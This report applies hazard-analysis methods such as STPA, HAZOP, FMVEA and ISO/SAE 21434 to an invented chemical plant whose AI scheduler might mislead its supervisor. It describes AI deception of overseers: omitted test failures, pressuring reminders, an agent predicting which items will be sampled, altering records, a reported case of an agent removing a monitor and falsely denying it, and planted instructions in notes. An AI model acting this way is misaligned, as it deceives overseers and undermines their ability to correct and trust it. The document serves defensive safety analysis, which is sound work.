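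Casey and colleagues used a procedure that a plant could copy. Their AI judges labelled what each message stated without knowing who had sent it, which room was dangerous or how the game ended. A fixed rule then combined those labels with the facts of the game. Three people classified a sample of 24 runs and agreed with the procedure's result 85% of the time. At the plant, one person could write down what the summary implies about the valve before another opens the test sheets. This protects the first person from hindsight bias, which is strong when everyone knows that a reactor has burst.

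### A graded record

None of the three definitions works alone, so the log should record the result of each one separately. An entry starts as *suspected* and can then receive up to three findings.

| Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Anyone's specific doubt about a named output and a named decision |
| Misleading in content | Two people independently compare the output with the original records, and both find a material fact false, missing or buried |
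| Decision changed | Other overseers with the full evidence and enough time mostly decide differently from those who receive the original output |
| Intent evidenced | A stated plan, or reruns in which the system's omissions depend on what the overseer knows |

The log should record each finding separately as yes, no or not established, because one finding can hold without the others. Flattery can change a decision without misleading content, and a deception can fail but still leave clear evidence of intent. "Not established" will be common, especially for pressure, because it is hard to recreate three weeks of reminders for a panel of other supervisors.

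The fake reviewer in the July exercise would be logged as "yes" for content and "no" for a changed decision. It would also be logged as "yes" for intent, because the model's reasoning described timing the second account to look independent. OpenAI's Astra agent falsely denied having removed a monitor, which would be a "yes" for content. The public accounts don't establish whether the denial changed anyone's decision, and OpenAI has no satisfying explanation of the cause, so the findings on a changed decision and on intent would remain open.

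An AI system's confession should not settle the question of intent. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes asking agents afterwards whether they had made false statements. In 2,768 transcripts, an agent admitted to a falsehood that the automatic check had not flagged, but a second check found a verifiable falsehood in only 795 of them. An audit of 104 transcripts also found that 23% of the automatic flags for false claims were wrong. An investigator should compare both confessions and flags with the original records.

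### What each event record needs

Investigators can reach these findings only if the plant keeps the right evidence, and some of it disappears quickly. For example, a scheduler may produce a different summary the next time someone opens the page.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Who authorised what, when and with how much time | Supervisor approved a one-year delay after eight minutes |
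| What the overseer saw | An exact copy, including reminders and the order in which they appeared | Summary listing one failure in 50 tests |
| What was true | Original records as they stood that day | Test sheets showing five failures |
| What the output left out | Each missing fact, and whether it was material | Four failures; the rate crosses her limit |
| Who was exposed | Everyone who received the output, and which version | Supervisor and safety engineer, same summary |
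| How it came to light | Who noticed, how and how long afterwards | A contractor mentioned the failures nine days later |

What an overseer sees can differ from what the system wrote. Casey and colleagues classified each run twice, once from everything the agent had written and once from the messages that reached the other players, because the game cut long messages short. The two classifications differed in 13 of the 392 runs. At the plant, the scheduler might list all five failures on line 40 of a page that displays only the first ten lines. The supervisor would still receive a misleading summary, so the content finding should rest on what she saw. Any finding about intent should rest on what the scheduler wrote, which in this case included all five failures, so the display limit is probably what misled her.

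The facts under "what was true" must come from a source other than the scheduler, or the investigator will be checking the scheduler's summary against the scheduler's own database. The facts should also date from the day of the decision. A jammed valve found in a test the following month doesn't make the earlier summary misleading.

Recording every recipient lets investigators compare the versions each one received. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists giving different information to different stakeholders as a sign that a model is manipulating decision-makers. Differences can be innocent, since an engineer needs more detail than a manager, so investigators should check whether a material fact reached one person and not another. The recipient list also shows which other approvals the plant should reopen. If the same summary covered 30 valves, the supervisor may have signed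 more than one bad postponement.

The last field is easy to neglect once somebody has found the problem, but it helps show whether the planned checks work. Finding an omission through a scheduled comparison with the test sheets is evidence that the comparison works, whereas if it surfaced only because a contractor happened to mention it, that is evidence that the planned checks missed it for nine days.

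## Finding the hazard before it occurs

A team can begin hazard analysis by studying a system's design to work out how it could cause harm, whereas an event record begins only after somebody has noticed a misleading output. With many older techniques, the team looks for parts that could break. At the invented chemical plant, it would find the relief valve but miss the supervisor who postpones the valve's test. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this hazard better, because analysts use it to look for unsafe decisions that people and machines can make while every part works as designed.

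*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in the company's services, and knowing about them earlier would probably have let Google avoid at least four major incidents.

### STPA's four steps at the plant

The plant's log already lists the losses (a death or a destroyed vessel) and the hazard (a reactor under pressure with no working way to vent it). Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the plant must not run its reactor under pressure without a working way to vent it.

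The team should add a hazard about the information that reaches the supervisor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent working inside an AI company. One of its eight hazards is that only automated components filter critical feedback before it reaches a human. The plant's version might be "The supervisor decides on valve tests using only records that the scheduler has selected." The team can check whether this is already true without proving that the scheduler has ever misled anyone.

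The analyst **draws the control structure**, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Orders, which STPA calls *control actions*, go down the page and feedback goes up. At the plant, the supervisor approves or rejects the scheduler's plans, the scheduler sends work orders to a contractor, and the contractor tests the valve. The contractor enters the result in a database, the scheduler reads the database, and the supervisor reads the scheduler's summary.

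Analysts list the **unsafe control actions** by considering four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The table shows these four ways for the supervisor's order to test the valve.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She does not give it | She postpones the test of a valve whose failure rate is above her limit |
| She gives it when it creates a hazard | She orders the test while the reactor is running, and the contractor removes its only relief valve |
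| She gives it at the wrong time | She waits two years when the valve's record called for a test after one |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | She calls off the test before the pressure is high enough to open the valve |

**Find the scenarios that cause them.** Carlucci and colleagues used four questions from the engineer John Thomas, which follow the control loop all the way round. Applied to the missing valve test, they produce these scenarios:

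- The feedback is correct, but the controller still acts unsafely. The supervisor knows about the failed tests and signs anyway, because the scheduler has reminded her three times that she is holding up production.
- The feedback is wrong. The summary leaves out most of the failed tests.
- The controller gives the right order, but it does not get through. She insists on the test, and the scheduler books it for a week when the contractor is away.
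- The order gets through, but the equipment does not respond as expected. The contractor frees the valve and it jams again the next day.

The scheduler could contribute to every scenario except the last. A team that looked only for false summaries would miss the reminders and the useless booking.

### When the feedback comes from the system under control

Engineers have always had to deal with bad feedback, such as a pressure gauge that sticks, and they usually add a second gauge. At the plant, however, the scheduler is one of the things the supervisor is supposed to control, and it also supplies most of what she knows. The scheduler can therefore cause errors in her process model, meaning her beliefs about what she controls, including her beliefs about the scheduler itself.

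The supervisor needs an accurate model of the scheduler as well as the valve. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list what a human controller can get wrong about an AI system, including its goals, capabilities, past behaviour and understanding of its own situation. The supervisor judges the scheduler mainly by how its earlier advice turned out. If its summaries hide the failures that followed that advice, the valve looks reliable and the scheduler looks trustworthy, so she has less reason to check the next summary.

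STPA can handle this with two changes to the control diagram. For every feedback arrow, analysts should list the components that can select or alter the information. If the arrow passes through the system under control, they should treat the information as that system's own report and look for another way to establish the same fact. The contractor's test sheets could provide one, but only if the scheduler cannot write to the place where the plant stores them.

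The other change is to draw the scheduler's recommendation as a possible control action on the supervisor. Barrett and colleagues discuss "control inversion", the idea that an AI system may come to control the people who are meant to control it. If the supervisor approves 98 of every 100 recommendations, the scheduler is in practice setting the test dates. The team should list the ways in which a recommendation could be unsafe, as it did for the supervisor's order.

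### From a scenario to a safety constraint

Analysts turn each scenario into requirements that somebody can check. Carlucci and colleagues write constraints at three levels: preventing the hazardous state, detecting and correcting it, and recovering after a loss. For the misleading summary, the plant's constraints might be:

| Purpose | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Before postponing a test, the supervisor must see the valve's original test sheets, from a store that the scheduler cannot change |
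| Detect and correct | If the summary and the sheets disagree about the number of failures, the plant must suspend the approval and test the valve |
| Recover | If a postponed valve turns out to have jammed and a loss follows, the plant must recheck every approval that relied on the scheduler's summaries in that period |

In the example, the sheets would show the supervisor that the valve's failure rate is above her limit, so she would refuse. An auditor can verify the constraint by checking who has permission to edit the store and whether the supervisor opened the sheets before signing.

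These constraints would not prevent the three reminders, because she already knows the facts in that scenario. The plant would need a separate rule, such as one that allows the scheduler one message per recommendation and sends any appeal to someone outside production.

### Guide words for messages

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed about 50 years ago, offers a different set of prompts. Qi, Conmy and colleagues describe the method in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. A team of experts divides a system into elements and combines a *guide word*, such as "no" or "more", with an attribute of each element, such as flow. Each combination describes a possible deviation from what the designers intended. The team then looks for the deviation's causes, the hazards it creates and ways to reduce them.

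Qi and colleagues adapted the guide words for systems that use machine learning. "More" and "less" refer to the amount of data instead of the volume of a liquid, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They tried the method on an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. When they applied "no action" to the point where the camera sends its data, they identified an erratic path through the water as a hazard and a missing sensor signal as one cause.

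They did not apply the words to messages that a system sends to its overseers, but doing so takes little adjustment. The team first has to write down what a message should do. Suppose the plant decides that whenever the scheduler wants to postpone a valve's test, it must send the supervisor all of that valve's test results two days before she has to decide.

| Guide word | Deviation | What the supervisor may conclude |
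|---|---|---|
| No | The message leaves out a valve whose test is overdue | Nothing is overdue |
| More | She receives 400 valve histories instead of four | She cannot read them all, so the first page will have to do |
| Less | She receives three years of results instead of ten | The valve rarely fails |
| Part of | She receives the test dates without the results | The valve passed each time |
| As well as | The results come with an estimate of lost production | A refusal would be unreasonable |
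| Other than | The results belong to a newer valve of the same type | This valve is reliable |
| Early | The message arrives before the latest test result | The record is complete |
| Late | The message arrives an hour before the contractor's booking lapses | There is no time to ask for the sheets |

Writing down the intended message is useful in itself, because if the plant has no written requirements for a summary, nobody can show that something is missing from it. The team can also apply the guide words to the recipients. For example, "other than" might mean that the safety engineer receives a different version from the supervisor.

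HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something departs from the design intent. But a message could contain every required result and arrive on time, yet include a persuasive argument for ignoring the failures. Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP partly because it assumes a clear design intent and does not model an adversary.

A team that considers deviations one at a time can also miss a pattern, so it should ask whether each deviation happens more often when the system needs an approval.

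### What analysts have found so far

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents, and deception of overseers appears in their results. Mylius analysed a published sketch of a safety case for an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. In that scenario, nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, so automated monitors look for suspicious work and a human auditor inspects what they find. In one of his loss scenarios, the agent persuades the auditor to pass malicious work as trustworthy.

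He traces this to several causes. The designers assumed that the auditor could resist psychological manipulation and that the agent would not attempt it. The agent's persuasive text could reach the auditor, the same auditor could deal with the agent repeatedly, and nobody checked the auditor's verdicts. Listing these causes is more useful than an entry reading "auditor error", because the company can block the text, rotate the auditors or add a second check. Rotation has a drawback, though. At the plant, a supervisor new to the unit would have less history with the scheduler but would also know less about the valves, so she might depend more on the scheduler's summary.

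Barrett and colleagues produced a table of prompts for analysts looking for scenarios. It links general failures of control to characteristics of AI. The entries under deception include an AI system giving inaccurate information to the sensors and one appearing compliant while acting independently of its controller.

They tested the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat groups. Staff check the agent by sampling both flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent works out which conversations staff will sample and follows its instructions only for those. In another, it alters the text of a conversation so that its decision looks correct.

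If the scheduler at the plant slants its summary of one of 30 postponements and the safety engineer checks three at random, she has a 10% chance of catching it. If the scheduler can predict which three she will check, it can summarize those accurately and her chance falls to zero. She should therefore draw the sample after the scheduler has written its summaries, and compare the sampled summaries with records it cannot change. The agency also compares the agent's flags with threats it learns about from other sources. This check doesn't rely on the agent, but it works only for threats that somebody else has found.

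Barrett and colleagues studied only AI inside the process that a human controls, and excluded AI that helps the human controller decide. The plant's scheduler is part of the process and also helps the controller decide. Their prompts are therefore a good start for identifying false information, but they help little in identifying advice that flatters or hurries the person receiving it.

The study by Carlucci and colleagues is the broadest of the three. They reconstructed a typical AI company from public documents and assumed it already had monitoring, code review and restricted execution. Using STPA, they identified about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 general types. In one type, the source of the feedback produces false signals. In others, a controller stops checking because past performance was good, or the important signal gets lost among routine data.

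One hazard in the analysis is that the system under evaluation influences the tools that monitor it or the criteria used to judge it. OpenAI's Astra agent did this when it replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring. This is some evidence that the analysis identifies realistic problems. But it is easy to match a broad hazard to an event afterwards, and OpenAI would not have learned from the entry which test to protect.

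Carlucci and colleagues also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which analysts search a description of an organisation for missing roles and feedback. Public documents name an executive who can expand an AI system's deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it, though companies may have assigned that power internally. The plant should likewise establish who can take the scheduler out of service, because a supervisor who suspects the scheduler needs to know.

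### Anchored reviewers and drifting controls

The third method Carlucci and colleagues used was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts use it to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm when nothing has failed. They describe each activity by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then trace how the output of one activity affects the others.

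When a coding agent attaches an explanation to its work, the reviewer reads it before the code or alongside it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the reviewer then tends to confirm what the agent says it intended instead of judging the code independently. They think this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They inferred the effect from how the work is arranged and did not measure it, but it has some support from an experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which explanations made false verdicts more convincing.

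If they are right, giving the supervisor more time would not be enough. The plant could instead show her the original test history and have her write down a provisional decision before she opens the scheduler's recommendation. If she then changes her mind, the safety engineer can see what changed it. This takes longer, so the plant might reserve it for equipment whose failure could kill someone.

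Controls can also weaken together. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the same policies govern the agent's permissions, the code reviews and the monitoring thresholds. Over several months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, and staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything. The agent produces more code, but the reviewers get no more time. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster and deal with fewer alarms. Several controls then give less protection than their number suggests.

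The plant could drift in the same way. If the scheduler's recommendations rise from ten a week to 40 and the supervisor's time stays the same, she will have two and a half minutes for each one instead of ten. A manager may also cut the safety engineer's sample because she has found nothing wrong for a year, though that could mean either that the scheduler is honest or that her check does not work. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking figures such as the amount of work per reviewer, the delay between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions. These would reveal the drift before an accident happens.

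They acknowledge an important gap in FRAM, which assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, and not from "deliberate optimisation against the controls". An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would break this assumption. None of their findings requires such an agent, so the findings remain useful for a system that misleads people by accident. But an analyst using FRAM would expect the quality of the agent's explanations to vary with ordinary conditions, whereas a strategic agent might save its most persuasive explanations for its worst code. STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, does allow for an adversary.

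FRAM also works best when analysts watch people at work. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how companies say the work happens. They have not confirmed that either pattern occurs in practice.

### How complete the list can be

Different analysts will produce different lists of hazards. Mylius refers to 18 for an AI company's internal research agent, while Carlucci and colleagues found eight for an internal coding agent. The studies differ in scope, but Carlucci and colleagues expect even analysts working from the same sources to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which at least leave a record of each judgement for others to challenge.

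No team can prove that its list is complete, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that guarantees it. Two teams can roughly estimate how much they have missed by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one batch of animals, then counting how many marked animals are in a second batch. Suppose one team at the plant finds 12 ways in which the scheduler could mislead an overseer and the other finds ten, with eight on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together the teams have found 14, so they have probably missed about one.

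This estimate depends on the teams working independently and on every item being about equally easy to find. If both teams start from suggestions by the same AI model, their lists will overlap more and they will underestimate what they have missed. A subtle kind of manipulation that neither team thinks of will not affect the estimate.

Analysts already use AI to look for hazards. Carlucci and colleagues had one instance of a language model generate their loss scenarios and another group them. They checked the results but warn that using AI this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a model to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. For less than $2, the model generated 1,159 possible hazards, which they merged into 50 with human supervision. They still relied on developers to judge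 which suggestions mattered.

That trade-off is worthwhile for a trail app, since the model may suggest hazards that a tired team would overlook. It is worse when the subject is how AI systems mislead people. A person reviewing the model's list can reject a bad entry but may not notice a missing one, just as the supervisor may not notice what the scheduler's summary leaves out. The team can keep most of the benefit by writing its own list of deceptive scenarios first and using the model only to add to it.

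Even a good list of hazards does not show which ones deserve the most attention. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards on their list, because estimating severity and likelihood requires operating data that AI companies have not published.

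## Rating a hazard whose source adapts: joining safety and security analysis

Safety engineers rate a hazard partly by how often things fail. If a type of valve has jammed four times in 200 valve-years of service, its failure rate is 0.02 per year, and next year's valves will probably jam at about the same rate. Security analysts can't assume that past rates will hold, because a burglar who finds the door locked will try a window. They rate a threat by what an opponent can do and wants to do, and by how hard the target is to reach.

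The owners of the hypothetical chemical plant would like a failure rate for its scheduler, as they would for other equipment. But the scheduler's training rewards approvals, so its summaries can change in response to the checks on them, as a burglar's methods change in response to locks.

### How engineers have joined the two analyses

Some joint methods add attackers to an existing safety table. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military developed in the 1950s, analysts list how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues added vulnerabilities and attackers to the table in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* and called the result FMVEA. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) does much the same for the hazard analysis that carmakers use. Analysts using this method score the resources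 and know-how each attack would require and the harm it would do, then pass the dangerous attacks on to the safety team.

Standards bodies mostly kept safety and security analysis separate but linked them. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) sets out a threat analysis for road vehicles that runs alongside their safety analysis, and DO-326A (2014) does the same for aircraft. IEC TR 63069 (2019), a technical report on industrial plants, has security staff set up a protected "security environment" and lets safety engineers assume that its protections work. The analyses are still separate in practice. A guide from the German car industry's association, VDA (2025), covers hazard analysis, threat analysis, FMEA and STPA in separate chapters.

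STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson presented in 2013, keeps the steps of STPA but has the team ask how an opponent, as well as an accident, could cause each unsafe control action. A stuck gauge and a forged reading can give an operator the same false belief, so one constraint may deal with both. The team doesn't have to estimate likelihoods, which avoids some guesswork but leaves them without a ranking. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for leaving out security problems that don't affect safety.

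### FMVEA, step by step

Schmittner and colleagues tried their method on an engine test stand. Its measuring devices record data and also report their own condition over the mobile phone network, so that staff elsewhere can plan maintenance.

The analysts begin by listing the system's functions, the device that performs each one, and the connections between devices. For each device, they then consider six kinds of threat, abbreviated as STRIDE: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For example, an attacker could spoof a measuring device and send a false report of its condition. The analysts rate this threat's severity as marginal, because a report that looks worse than the truth only causes unnecessary maintenance.

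Next they add up four scores from 1 to 3. An insider gets 3 for motivation and 1 for capability. The phone link gets 3 because anyone can reach it and 2 because its components are on sale. The insider's total is 9 on a scale from 4 to 12, compared with 8 for an ordinary hacker. The result is a table row listing the weakness, the threat, its effect, its severity and the attack probability.

The same row would look very different at the chemical plant. Schmittner and colleagues note that a false report can also look *better* than the truth, hiding a defect. For a relief valve, that would be Catastrophic. They also admit that nobody has calibrated the scores against failure probabilities, so a score of 9 can't be compared with a 2% chance that a valve has jammed. They add that the attacker scores work only for human attackers.

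### ISO/SAE 21434, step by step

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify assets | A description of the vehicle part and its connections | What needs protecting, such as the accuracy of braking messages |
| Rate the impact | The harm if that protection fails | Severe, major, moderate or negligible |
| Find attack paths | The design and its known weaknesses | The steps an attacker would take |
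| Rate feasibility | The time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment each path demands | High, medium, low or very low |
| Determine the risk | Impact and feasibility | A value from 1 to 5 |
| Choose a treatment | The risk value | A decision to avoid, reduce, share or keep the risk |

Feasibility replaces likelihood here. One of the standard's scoring schemes assigns points for each demand on the attacker. A total of 13 or less means an attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means its feasibility is very low.

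Suppose an outsider wants to delete failed tests from the chemical plant's database. He needs up to a month (4 points), an expert's skill (6), confidential knowledge (7), a moderately difficult opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0). The total is 21, so feasibility is low, and reaching that rating didn't require an estimate of how often outsiders try.

The scale counts what an attacker still needs to obtain. The scheduler already has everything it needs to leave the same failures out of its summary, bury them among 400 valve histories, or hurry the supervisor, so all three score zero. The scale is good at separating easy attacks from hard ones when the attacker starts outside the system, but it gives every route open to the scheduler the same rating.

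### The asset is also the source

These methods mostly assume an attacker who is separate from the equipment and wants to get at it, and even FMVEA's insider is a person. The scheduler is an asset because an intruder could tamper with it, but it can also be the source of the harm.

The omission of failed tests fits none of the six STRIDE threats. The scheduler uses its own identity, has permission to write the summary and does not alter the stored data. DO-326A covers *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction*, meaning human action through unauthorised access or use. This excludes an authorised system doing its normal job. IEC TR 63069's assumption also fails, because a misleading scheduler is inside the security environment that safety engineers have been told to rely on. STPA-Sec works best because its diagram already shows the scheduler supplying the supervisor's feedback, but only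 if the analysts are willing to treat a component of the system as the adversary.

AI developers have the same difficulty. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) borrows a security scale from the research organisation RAND that mainly addresses the theft of models. Google also applies the scale to models that might be misaligned, and concedes in a footnote that RAND did not design it specifically for that case.

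### Trust boundaries

A *trust boundary* is a line on a system diagram marking where information passes from a less trusted place to a more trusted one and has to be checked. The chemical plant's security staff would normally draw it around the company network. A contractor's email crosses the line and gets scanned, but the scheduler's summaries never cross it.

The plant needs a second line, drawn around the scheduler and everything it can write to. Any database the scheduler can edit belongs inside that line, no matter who owns it. Anything that comes out is unverified until someone compares it with a record from outside the line. The first line has to stay too, because a contractor could still plant instructions in his notes.

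Some commercial designs already have parts of both. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers screen web pages and emails for hidden instructions, and fixed rules outside the model limit which addresses it can open. Another layer inspects the agent's own commands, because an agent working on a hard problem may attempt an unsafe shortcut. The design also has the user confirm high-impact actions, but this approval has the same weakness as the supervisor's.

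To limit the cost, the plant could apply the second line first to approvals that could kill someone.

### Logs, alarms and updates

Security staff can protect a log with a *hash chain*, in which each entry carries a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the codes that follow. This stops the scheduler from rewriting its history undetected, but it doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when the scheduler wrote it. A separate program should therefore record what appeared on the supervisor's screen, and the contractor should upload his own results.

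The scheduler also shouldn't be able to change who receives an alarm or what sets it off. In OpenAI's Slack case, a test alarm every morning would have exposed the emptied recipient lists within a day, if it took the same route as real alarms and somebody was expecting it.

Updates are harder because security and safety staff want different things. Schmittner and colleagues point out that security measures go out of date much sooner than safety measures, so security staff want patches installed quickly, while safety engineers want to test a change before they rely on it. The scheduler's supplier might close a security hole by retraining the model, leaving the plant with an adviser whose honesty nobody has tested. The plant could ask the supplier to deliver fixes to the surrounding software separately from changes to the model. Staff could then install the fixes at once and hold back a new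 model until it has summarised old cases whose answers they know. The scheduler must not write or choose those tests. Retraining on last month's approvals also counts as an update, even if the version number stays the same.

### Responses that need the system's help

Many safety responses send a command to the faulty system and trust the reply. If the safety engineer suspects the scheduler and asks it for every postponement it has recommended since March, her list comes from the source she suspects. She should compile the list from the signed approvals instead. She should also be able to stop the scheduler by withdrawing its permissions rather than asking it to stop.

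Someone still has to plan the tests while the scheduler is off. Testing every relief valve once a year on a fixed calendar would be wasteful, but the plant could switch to it the same afternoon. Without such a fallback, shutting down the scheduler halts maintenance planning, and staff will be reluctant to do that on suspicion alone.

### Where safety and security disagree

| Question | What safety favours | What security favours | A compromise |
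|---|---|---|---|
| How much should the scheduler explain? | Full reasons, so that the supervisor can spot a mistake | Little free text, so that it has less room to persuade | Dates, results and record numbers first; the argument only after she has written a provisional decision |
| Who can switch it off? | Anyone on shift, at once | Named people with a login, to keep intruders out | Anyone can stop it, but only the safety engineer can restart it |
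| Who knows which approvals she will recheck? | Everyone, so that staff trust the process | Nobody, until the summaries are finished | Publish the method, draw the sample afterwards, and keep it off systems the scheduler can read |

The conflict over explanations is the most serious, because both sides have evidence. Limits on message length and speed made the AI less persuasive in the AISI and Oxford experiments. But a short message also gives the scheduler an excuse for leaving things out, and sometimes the supervisor needs a paragraph about a new type of seal. Specifying what a summary must contain is safer than limiting only its length.

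### Likelihood without a failure rate

Severity is fairly easy to rate. The rating in the log should be based on the worst state that the approval could allow, not on how bad the misleading sentence looks. The same kind of omission is Negligible if it concerns the office lighting but Catastrophic if it concerns the reactor's valve.

The usual methods fail at estimating likelihood. Suppose the safety engineer checks 300 summaries and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all summaries were slanted, the chance of finding none would be only 5% (0.99 to the power of 300), so she might conclude that the true rate is below 1%. In general, *n* clean checks put the rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. But this works only if the summaries she checked resemble the ones she didn't, and they may not if the scheduler can predict her checks.

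The recorded count can also fall while the hazard gets worse. Suppose the scheduler slants 20 summaries in its first year and she catches 60% of them. The log shows 12, and eight get through. After retraining, it slants 30 in ways that are harder to spot, and she catches 30% of them. The log now shows nine, and 21 get through. The recorded frequency has dropped by a quarter, while the number of misled approvals has more than doubled.

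Even this evidence, the 300 clean summaries, came from the old model, so replacing that model resets the count to zero. Some of the earlier record may carry over if the two models are similar, but someone has to show that they are.

Data on attack frequency are scarce in conventional industrial security too. Schmittner and colleagues cite an experiment with *honeypots*, decoy systems meant to attract attackers, which recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. They advise against treating such figures as valid for quantitative analysis.

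### Assuming the attempt

If the rate at which the scheduler tries to mislead the supervisor is unknown, an analyst can assume that it will try every time and rate only the barriers. This is normal in security, where a bank doesn't choose its vault by estimating how many people want to rob it. The assumption also avoids any argument about motive.

Its main advantage is that staff can test barriers far more easily than they can test the scheduler's tendencies. They can plant known errors in summaries and count how many the overseers miss. If a supervisor with the original test sheets catches all 60 planted errors, her miss rate is probably below 5%. If a records clerk who counts failures from the sheets catches all 30, his miss rate is probably below 10%. If the two fail independently, at most about one attempt in 200 would get past both.

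If the scheduler is honest, the assumption makes the plant pay for barriers against something that never happens. The calculation also still depends partly on the source, because a miss rate measured on planted errors holds only for similar errors, and a more capable model could find a kind that nobody planted.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers can instead measure a model's capabilities and act when they reach a set level. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a *Critical Capability Level* for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

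A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably add harm on a severe scale. Google labels this level exploratory and files it under misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. The framework covers models that get around their own overseers under a separate, lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the tracked level if it can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The hazard at the plant partly fits both levels.

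Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses one model under an earlier version of the framework. Its newer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation and loss of control in separate chapters. In a summary that Zvi reproduces in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google states that it cannot rule out that Argon without mitigations is approaching the stealth level. The summary does not list manipulation among the areas where Google cannot rule this out.

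The case for thresholds is that they can prompt action before anyone is hurt. Developers can give each new model the same tests, and Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy (whether a model changes minds) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics). A chemical plant could not run studies of that size itself.

A good result would offer the plant little reassurance, though. Leaving out four failed tests takes no persuasive skill, so a model far below the manipulation threshold could do it. Results also varied by topic in DeepMind's own experiments, and nobody has tested relief valves as a topic. Zvi reports that Argon much more often recognises that it is being tested than earlier models did, with conflicting evidence on how much this matters. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that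 welcomes the new version overall, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Ranges from expert judgement

Experts can weigh evidence that no single test captures, such as the scheduler's scoring rule, incidents elsewhere and the quality of the plant's records. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) similarly used several kinds of evidence to argue for a level of risk. It asked METR for an outside review and published the review with the report.

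A wide range of estimates can still be enough to settle a decision. Suppose the plant's experts put the chance of a burst caused by a misleading summary, over the reactor's life, between 1 in 800 and 1 in 20. On the US defence department's scale, that range runs from Occasional to Probable. A Catastrophic hazard is High risk at either level, so the experts don't need to narrow the range. If the low end were 1 in 10,000, the range would extend into Remote, where the risk is only Serious, and the log should keep the higher rating until there is better evidence.

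Expert estimates are weak in this field because experts get almost no feedback. A weather forecaster learns every day whether it rained, but a panel that puts undetected manipulation at 2% may never find out whether the right figure was 0.2% or 20%. The panel's members may also have read the same few incident reports, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

The best way to rate this hazard in the plant's log is to assume that the system will attempt to manipulate or deceive its overseers, because the rating then depends mostly on things the plant can test. Experts can supply the few numbers that staff can't measure, and a supplier's capability results are most useful as a reason to review the rating.

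### The completed entry

The entry below uses invented figures. Other protections should keep the pressure from rising high enough to need the relief valve more than once in 1,000 years, which gives a 2% chance over the reactor's 20-year life. The supervisor estimates a 2% chance that the valve is jammed, which makes the lifetime chance of a burst 1 in 2,500. That likelihood is Remote, so the risk is Serious. The true chance of a jam is 10%, which raises the lifetime chance of a burst to 1 in 500. That likelihood is Occasional, so the risk is High.

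With the two checks in place, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. Despite this large reduction, the remaining risk is still Serious, because the Remote band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Supervisor decides on relief-valve tests using only records that the scheduler has selected [loss of life; loss of the vessel] |
| Causes | Scoring rule that rewards approvals; downtime target; unread notes field; instructions planted in contractors' notes |
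| Applies to | The model installed on 3 March, with its present instructions and permissions |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Before barriers | Occasional (1 in 500), assuming an attempt every time; High risk |
| First barrier | Supervisor reads the original test sheets before the summary. Owner: operations manager. Evidence: caught 60 of 60 planted errors |
| Second barrier | Clerk counts the failures from the sheets, and a mismatch blocks the approval. Owner: safety engineer. Evidence: caught 30 of 30 planted errors |
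| Further measure | One message per recommendation, to limit pressure. Owner: operations manager. No evidence yet, so no credit in the rating |
| Fallback | Yearly tests on a fixed calendar. Owner: maintenance manager |
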